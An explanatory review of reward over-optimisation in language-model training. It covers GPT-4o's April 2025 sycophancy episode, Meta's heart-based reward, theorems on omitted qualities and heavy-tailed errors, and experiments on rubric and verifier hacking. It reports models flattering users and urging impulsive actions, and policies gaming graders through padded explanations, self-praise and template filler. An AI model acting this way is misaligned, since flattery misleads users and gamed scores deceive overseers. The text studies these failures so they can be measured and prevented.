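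Human judges can also be a poor gold standard. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average. In 2020 the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 2020 labellers therefore wanted roughly what the developers wanted, but ChatGPT's users had no such training.

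### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of sound judgement. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

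GPT-4o's training combined several weighted reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

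A small change in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4, the honest answer leads by 0.2. If the thumbs signal's weight is 0.6 instead, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training will make it more common.

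The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update. Its second account calls this decision "the wrong call".

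Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users, and three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who examined the model closely had doubts that the metrics did not reflect.

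Most of OpenAI's remedies concerned review before launch. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to refine its training techniques and to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it did not announce that it would drop the thumbs signal.

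Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and return visits would be a bad substitute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI later withdrew.

### How far the update fits the definition

Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, treats the episode as over-optimisation. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always raises whichever reward is easiest to raise, so the thumbs signal outweighed the others. He may be right, but OpenAI's accounts include no training curves that could confirm it. To demonstrate over-optimisation in the strict sense, OpenAI would need judgements of the model at several stages of training, but its accounts compare only the finished update with the previous version.

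GPT-4o's reward had also changed. Stiennon and colleagues kept one reward model and varied the amount of optimisation, so they could attribute the decline to optimisation. GPT-4o's new mix of rewards may have favoured flattery from the first step, in which case its responses would not have improved before getting worse.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide the mathematics for both possibilities. They consider prompts that reveal a user's false belief, and ask when optimisation makes a policy endorse it more often. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the answer depends on the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ that it gives to responses. If a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's responses endorse the belief, that fraction changes by

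$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses that endorse the belief and responses that correct it, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement increases exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

Suppose that 30% of responses endorse the belief at the start, and that endorsements score 1 while corrections score 0. Optimisation raises the share of endorsements to 54% with $\beta = 1$ and to 90% with $\beta = 1/3$. In this example, more optimisation always increases sycophancy, so stopping early can only limit the harm.

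Now suppose that corrections all score 1, while endorsements score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 6. Corrections have the higher average score, and with $\beta = 2$ the share of endorsements falls from 30% to 24%. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to 44%, because the exponential gives the rare high scores so much weight. This is the familiar pattern of improvement followed by decline. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favour agreement, but their results don't show which of the two patterns GPT-4o followed.

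Meta published figures for a similar reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They kept the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried the new reward at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts increased by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

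Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell, with a larger drop at the higher weight. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. The chatbot's tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and over-optimisation led to repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, so farewells were an easy way to raise the predicted score.

Neither tested version shows over-optimisation if real hearts are the gold reward, since predicted and actual hearts rose together, but both got worse if the gold reward is helpfulness. Whether GPT-4o was over-optimised also depends on the choice of gold reward. Users in the A/B test approved of the update, but OpenAI decided against it a few days later after further consideration.

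The two OpenAI cases differ most in whether a more accurate reward model would have helped. In 2020 it would have, because the reward model failed to predict what its labellers would prefer. In 2025, a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly could still have made GPT-4o sycophantic, because users sometimes reward flattery. More comparisons of the same kind, or an ensemble of reward models, would not correct that.

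The published evidence supports a gap between proxy and gold at the end of training, if OpenAI's later judgement counts as gold. The finished model did well on measures close to users' immediate approval and badly by the company's own standard. How much the thumbs signal contributed is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked, whereas the company said only that each change "may have played a part". They also report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic, so some of the problem predates the April update.

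OpenAI could separate these causes by repeating the training with one change left out each time and asking expert testers to compare saved versions from every run. If the flattery appeared only late in training, stopping earlier would have prevented it, but if it grew from the start, the reward needed to change.

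## What happens when a reward leaves out a quality

A reward that perfectly measures everything it covers can still make a policy worse if it omits a quality people care about and the policy has to trade that quality against the others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that the policy is certain to get worse under specific conditions. Gao and colleagues compared the decline in their own experiments to this theorem.

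### Three qualities and one budget

In a made-up example, answers have three qualities: detail ($a$), polish ($b$) and accuracy ($c$). A policy has 12 units of effort to divide among them. The true value of an answer is $\ln a+\ln b+\ln c$, so each extra unit of a quality adds less than the one before. The proxy measures detail and polish exactly but omits accuracy, so it equals $\ln a+\ln b$.

| Detail, polish, accuracy | Effort used | Proxy | True value |
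|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 | 8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 12 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 12 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

At first the policy has four units to spare, so it can add detail and polish without reducing accuracy, and both rewards rise. The even split is the best possible allocation. From there, the proxy can rise only if the policy takes effort away from accuracy. Moving the first three units raises the proxy by 0.64 and lowers the true value by 0.75. Moving the next 0.8 units raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.47. If accuracy drops to 0.02, the proxy rises by another 0.03 and the true value falls to −0.33. Further shifts can lower the true value without limit but can't raise the proxy above 3.58.

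This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and it needs neither noise nor a reward model that breaks down on unfamiliar text.

### The theorem

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, the world has several attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising for ever. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. Their only assumption about the optimisation method is that it eventually pushes the proxy as high as possible.

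They first prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower that attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy counts. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below $u$. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is.

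The example with $u = 3$ illustrates the proof. Compactness guarantees that one of the allocations with a true value of at least 3 has the highest proxy score. That allocation is roughly (5.69, 5.69, 0.62), and it scores 3.48, so any policy that scores higher has a true value below 3. Higher scores are possible, because moving a little more effort from accuracy to detail raises the proxy further.

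The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a way of optimising it that repeatedly brings utility back to an acceptable level.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, optimising it eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The loss is limited in this example, since fully optimising two attributes still gives a utility of about 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split across all four.

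### When an omission does no harm

The second condition matters a great deal in practice. Something outside the reward, such as a separate check, may keep accuracy from falling below a floor. In the example, if that floor is above about 0.48, even fully optimising the proxy leaves the answer better than its starting value of 2.77, though still worse than the best answer.

An omission also does no harm while the policy has resources to spare, as in the first step of the table, or when people are indifferent to the trade. For example, if the true value were $a+b+c$, every way of spending the 12 units would be worth 12.

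Rewarding one quality can also improve a related quality that the reward leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an economic model of employees with several tasks to AI systems, and note that effort spent on reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. The omitted quality benefits only partially unless the two change together exactly.

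Wang and Huang's model also allows for a policy that responds only partly to its reward. The policy puts weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on the reward and weight $1-\lambda$ on what its designers want. If the reward weights detail and polish correctly, the omitted quality keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its proper weight. In the running example, $\lambda = 0.5$ leads to the allocation (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), worth 4.01, close to the best possible 4.16. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value falls to 2.93. Wang and Huang prove that omitted qualities never get more effort than they should, but how much effort they lose depends on $\lambda$.

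### What a short list of features leaves out

A short list of features removes many of the accidental cues that an ordinary reward model picks up. But an ordinary reward model may also reward tact or caution even if nobody has named them, whereas a short list gives no weight to any quality it omits, unless a listed feature happens to capture it. A developer who switches to named features may therefore replace one cause of over-optimisation with another.

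Wang and Huang give a weak argument that an ordinary reward model is no better. They say a single score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback, but the harm from optimising a score depends on which qualities affect it. A single score that weighted every quality correctly would be the true value itself, and optimising it would do no harm.

A longer list of rewarded qualities helps only if it includes those that the policy would otherwise sacrifice. These are often hard to list in advance, such as relevance or the absence of subtle errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training on detailed checklists made answers more complete but less correct, less concise and less relevant.

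The list of qualities to check may also have to grow as the policy becomes able to do more. Wang and Huang assume that some pairs of tools create a new quality to check, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so the share of qualities checked shrinks unless spending on evaluation grows just as fast.

### Holding qualities still and updating the proxy

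Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the policy leaves every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, so over-optimisation disappears. Starting from (2, 2, 4), a policy that keeps accuracy at 4 stops at the best allocation, but only because accuracy happened to start at the right level. Starting from (2, 2, 1), it would stop at (5.5, 5.5, 1), which is an improvement but not the best allocation. In practice, it is hard to keep a large and partly unknown set of qualities constant.

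Their other remedy is to change the proxy as training proceeds. This can't work if the optimiser wastes resources, because it might then destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the optimiser reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for increasing the proxy.

The proxy should then contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained from one more unit of the resource. In the example, the sensitivity of detail is $1/a$. At (2, 2, 4) the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the proxy should contain detail and polish. At (5.5, 5.5, 1) they are 0.18, 0.18 and 1, so it must include accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a well-chosen proxy guarantees improvement near the current state. Updating the proxy repeatedly extends the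 guarantee, as long as the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

Combining the two remedies works best. At each stage the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the rest stay fixed. From (5.5, 5.5, 1), the first step lowers detail to raise accuracy and reaches (3.25, 5.5, 3.25), which has a value of 4.06. The next step lowers polish to raise detail, which increases the value to 4.13, and further steps approach 4.16.

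These guarantees require people to know what they currently value most, including qualities the present proxy leaves out. Collecting new comparisons on a policy's latest answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did, is a practical way to learn this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw a parallel with business contracts, which rarely cover every situation. The parties often plan to renegotiate once they know more.

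### When a KL penalty protects quality

A KL penalty is a blunt version of the first remedy because it discourages every change in what a policy writes, whether or not the change affects an omitted quality. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They showed that a policy can exploit very large errors despite the penalty, unless those errors are rare enough. The KL divergence needed to produce such errors shows how rare they must be.

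Suppose that a policy gives responses with an error of about $t$ with probability $1/t$. This adds about 1 to its average proxy reward. If such errors had probability $q$ under the starting policy, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{1/t}{q}$$

For $t = 1{,}000$, the divergence is about 500 if errors follow a standard normal distribution, about 1 if their tail is $e^{-t}$, and about 0.006 if their tail is $1/t^2$, as in the earlier example. The divergence falls towards zero as $t$ grows when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their tail probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

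Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can exceed any given target for the average proxy reward while staying within any given KL limit, however small. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting one can't be much better, so almost all of the gain is error. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then give up quality to reach more extreme errors.

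With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty raises true quality, but the proof assumes that the errors are independent of quality. Leaving a quality out of the reward breaks that independence. In the running example, the proxy exceeds the true value by $-\ln c$, so the error grows as accuracy falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

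Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with variance 1. An error with variance 4 affects only responses whose quality is between −1 and 1. If one keeps the responses with a proxy reward above 1, their average quality is about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to about 0.34, because most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones with large errors. (The paper gives the limit for ever-higher thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, but quality still stops improving.)

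The outcome also depends on how quality and error are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising as selection for a high proxy strengthens, even when the two are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors accompany low quality, and selection for a high proxy drives quality to its minimum. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang described.

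Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but a limit can be a mistake. A trading system with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a catastrophic loss than a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. In the $1/t^2$ example, the order-2 Rényi divergence stays at about 0.69 however large $t$ becomes, so the penalty no longer vanishes as errors become rarer and larger.

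### An omission measured with an exact checker

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program computes true quality exactly, whereas most experiments can only estimate it. The task concerns access policies that allow or block an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. A language model sees a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. The program then identifies which features the explanation cites.

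A good explanation has high recall and high precision. Recall measures how fully it covers a minimal sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any such reason. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, minus deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision.

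Arunkumar and colleagues then trained models against degraded checkers while the exact checker scored every answer. One degraded checker ignored precision and tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. Adding an irrelevant feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so this checker did not penalise padding. One answer late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. The degraded checker gave it 1.00, but the answer's precision was 0.375 and its true reward was 0.55.

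The model had 4 billion parameters and started with a true reward of 0.731 on unseen policies. After 150 training steps, its score from the degraded checker was 0.940, but its true reward had fallen to 0.667. A second run ended at 0.639. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the model could improve. The padded explanations cited more features but used fewer words, so a check on length would have missed the problem. A different checker, which measured recall but not precision, had a similar effect, with a score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

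Leaving more out of the reward did not do more damage. With a checker that scored only the decision and not the reasons, true reward still ended at 0.714. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A checker with an outdated copy of the policy, missing one rule, also did no clear harm. Its scores were far too low, but it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and this kind of training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare.

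The padding recurred when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, but the damage was smaller. In the original runs, training with the sufficiency checker left the true reward 0.204 and 0.232 lower than training on the exact reward did. In ten new runs, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in seven of them it exceeded two standard errors. These gaps include improvement that the model missed, so they don't establish that its true reward fell each time. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the smaller gaps, including numerical precision and the number of weights they trained, but the model's starting ability did matter. When they gave the second model more preparatory training, the true reward reached in its exact-reward run rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the gap with the faulty checker grew from 0.017 to 0.087.

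## Rewards built from named qualities

If a developer specifies the qualities that a reward measures, the policy should have fewer accidental cues to exploit. Go and colleagues tested this idea with 13 named qualities, and used the resulting reward to choose among finished responses. More recent work scores responses against lists of criteria, called rubrics, and uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Rewards built from named qualities resisted over-optimisation well when used to choose among finished responses, but much less well in reinforcement learning.

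### How the compositional model scores a response

Go and colleagues call their reward a compositional preference model. Its 13 qualities are helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, freedom from bias, freedom from repetition, suitable length, attention to the user's context and attention to the user's preferences. A language model rates the response from 1 to 10 on each, using a separate prompt for each quality. The number of tokens in the response is a fourteenth feature.

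The researchers rescale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. If $f_c$ is the rescaled value of feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is the weight that logistic regression gives it, the score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{c=1}^{14}\lambda_c\,f_c(x,y)$$

One of the paper's examples is the question "What things can I create with java programming?" The first response is a sentence about Java as a language for creating applications, and the second is the single word "Robots". The paper gives GPT-3.5's ratings on five of the qualities:

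| Quality | Weight | Sentence about Java | "Robots" | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.12 | −0.24 | 0.10 |

On these five qualities, the sentence scores 1.02 and "Robots" scores 0.09. The difference of 0.93, nearly half of which comes from factuality, corresponds to a 72% chance that a person prefers the sentence. A standard reward model would give only the two totals.

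The weights are harder to interpret, because the qualities overlap and the regression can divide the credit among them in odd ways. Readability has a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 supplies the ratings, but −0.120 when the ratings come from Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters. With Flan-T5's ratings, the reward is therefore higher for the less readable of two otherwise equal responses.

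### Two models fitted on separate halves of the data

A standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL has billions of adjustable weights, so it can learn to reward a phrase that happened to appear in several preferred responses. The compositional model fits only 14 weights to the comparisons, so such a phrase can raise the score only if it raises one of the ratings or makes the response longer.

A standard result in statistics is that fitting $k$ weights to $N$ comparisons adds about $k/(2N)$ to the average penalty on new comparisons, relative to the best possible weights. With 14 weights, this is about 0.0007 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.014 for 500, both small compared with the penalty of 0.693 for guessing.

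Go and colleagues tested the effect by fitting two reward models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. A smaller Flan-T5 model wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. In each pair, one reward model picked the best of $n$ responses, and the researchers compared the two models' average scores for the winners. If the first model's high scores come from chance patterns in its half of the data, the second model will not share them.

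The two standard models diverged as $n$ grew to 256, while the two compositional models stayed close. The researchers ran the version with GPT-3.5's ratings only up to $n = 16$ because of the computation required. When they varied the amount of training data, the compositional models became consistent at around 500 comparisons. Standard models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

Agreement between the halves does not show that the scores are right, because both compositional models used the same language model to rate responses and so shared any mistakes in its ratings. One of the paper's examples contains such a mistake. A response to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa claimed that it "was painted by Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". GPT-3.5 rated this response above average for factuality, and gave it as much credit for detail as a correct answer that named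 Leonardo da Vinci. On the five qualities in the table, the false answer scores 0.74 and the correct one 1.51, where an average response scores 0.

### The gold-proxy test and the win rates

Go and colleagues also repeated the gold-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, using two reward models trained on larger datasets to provide the gold rewards. The gap between proxy and gold rewards grew with $n$ for every kind of reward model, but it was smaller for the compositional models, and the gold reward began to diverge later.

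The rank correlations below compare the average proxy reward with the average gold reward as $n$ increases. A value of 1 means the gold reward rose whenever the proxy did. The win rates come from a separate test, in which Claude 2 compared the highest-scoring of 16 responses under each reward with a random response from the same 16. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP contains questions and replies from online forums.

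| Reward | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 ratings | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both rewards use the same underlying model and data. The GPT-3.5 correlations cover only the range up to $n = 16$, where there is less over-optimisation to detect. On HH-RLHF, the difference between win rates of 0.742 and 0.588 is several times the standard error of about 0.03, but on SHP the difference is smaller than the standard error.

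The list of qualities accounts for only a small part of this advantage. When Go and colleagues kept just the helpfulness rating, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707, more than three-quarters of the way from the standard model's to the full compositional model's. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a language model for a rating instead of training one on at most 20,000 comparisons. Six features did about as well as all 14. One of the gold judges, a standard reward model with much more training data, reached 0.829.

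These tests also applied fairly light optimisation. Choosing the best of 256 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, while OpenAI's final summarisation policies in 2020 reached 14 and 18. Go and colleagues never trained a policy against their reward. The model that wrote the responses had only 780 million parameters, and another AI, which may share some of the raters' preferences, judged their quality.

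### Rubrics as the reward in training

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a reward similar to the compositional model, and the researchers did use this one in reinforcement learning. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal contains judgemental language, and had a language model check each one. They then fitted a reward to rankings derived from written rules. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gave 7 points for a short apology and a statement of inability, took off a point for each undesirable quality, and ranked any response with disallowed content lowest. The researchers combined the fitted reward with an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

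Rubric rewards go further and give each prompt its own list. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If $s_k$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, then

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards on medical and scientific questions. Their medical rubrics average about 30 criteria of mixed quality. One rubric concerns the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It gives credit for the correct age range, but also for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for using two technical names at least twice each. It rewards both a brief answer and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors.

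The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, here 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to new prompts with different rubrics. The gold judge was too expensive to grade every training response because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

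In the medical run with the 8B model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell slightly, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Meanwhile, the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. The gold score fell much further in the science run, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, every science response ran to the length limit, and the responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

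Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift its curve but could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose. Although a gold judge that became harsher as the policy's style changed could still produce this pattern, the policy's templates and the criteria on which the judges disagreed suggest a real decline. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o mini accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of all graded criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

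### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fixed list of criteria. If a tidy summary satisfies "well-organized" once, it will earn the same credit at every later step and on every prompt whose rubric includes that criterion. Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

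Dropout leaves a response's average lead over its group unchanged except for scale, but makes some leads less reliable. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both responses lead by 2 points on average. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training should therefore progress more slowly towards tricks that satisfy one criterion than towards broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

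The table gives the average gold scores, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600:

| Training run | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed peak scores, so its benefit comes from a slower decline. Most of the decline still remained. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The difference between the 8B runs persisted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. In the medical run, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered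 everything that mattered.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated the 4B medical run that hid half the criteria. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the repeat showed no gain. The science results are more convincing, because all six dropout runs beat the corresponding run without dropout.

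Dropout can fail to hide a requirement that appears several times in a rubric. If three criteria contain the same requirement and each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similarly worded criteria and hid each group as a unit, which raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their reported comparisons. The largest gain, again in the 4B medical setting, depends on which runs one compares. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

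Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, independently tested rubric dropout with a 4B policy and a different training judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Dropout improved late-training scores on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Without it, scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily during chat training while the total rubric score rose.

Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced rubrics, in which most of the criteria fall under a few broad qualities. Their method sorts criteria into groups such as factual reliability and communication style, compares responses separately on each group, and gives every group equal weight. On chat, this improved the late-training score by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the better version of dropout. On medical questions, where the criteria were already more balanced, the two methods did about equally well.

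### How much the optimiser explains

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the policy already produces. If a trick appears in one response in 10,000, a set of 256 responses has about a 2.5% chance of including it. After the trick appears once in training, reinforcement learning can make it more common at every step.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to discover a flaw in its reward. They deliberately added a flaw to a rubric reward by giving a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format. The 4B policy exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, possibly because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks. The bonus could greatly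 reduce performance. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

A test that only selects among existing responses could easily miss such flaws, so the good results of Go and colleagues don't establish that their reward would remain reliable during training. But the choice of optimiser can't fully explain those results. Best-of-n sampling also produced over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the standard reward model did badly under the same selection that the compositional model withstood. The damage can also happen quickly. In one set of medical runs described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a measure of whether answers were appropriate fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

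### How much the judge explains

Mahmoud and colleagues isolated the judge's effect by training the same 7B policy on the same medical rubrics with two judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which Yang and colleagues also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

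The researchers also used three stronger models to check the criteria for which each judge had newly begun to give credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or were merely on the right topic.

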